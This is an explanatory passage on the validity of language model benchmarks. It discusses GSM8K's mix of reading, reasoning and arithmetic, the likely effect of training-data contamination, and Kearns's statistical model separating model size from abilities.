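A mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Even if every question is correct, a model's score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles large numbers. Testing the model on the same problems with larger numbers would reveal this limitation, while rechecking the answer key would not.

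Bean and colleagues take GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems, as an example. Solving them takes reading, reasoning and arithmetic, so a wrong answer could reflect a weakness in any of the three. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator to reduce the role of arithmetic, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the other skills separately. Models also scored markedly lower on new questions of the same kind, probably because their training data included the originals. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but say that claims about logical reasoning in general need further argument.

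Combining many benchmarks can reduce the effect of faults that differ between them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that the combined score may still not measure an ability. Psychologists use factor models, which explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. For language models, the main factor often reflects little more than the number of parameters, because larger models do better on almost everything. Adding more benchmarks that also favour large models would not separate size from reasoning ability.

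Kearns instead uses a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and scores depend on both abilities and random measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, the model predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately than an earlier method that ignores measurement error. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original scores, because a real ability should carry over to tests that weren't used to estimate it. But the held-out tests came from the same collection, so neither the estimates nor the check would reveal a skill that the whole collection omits.
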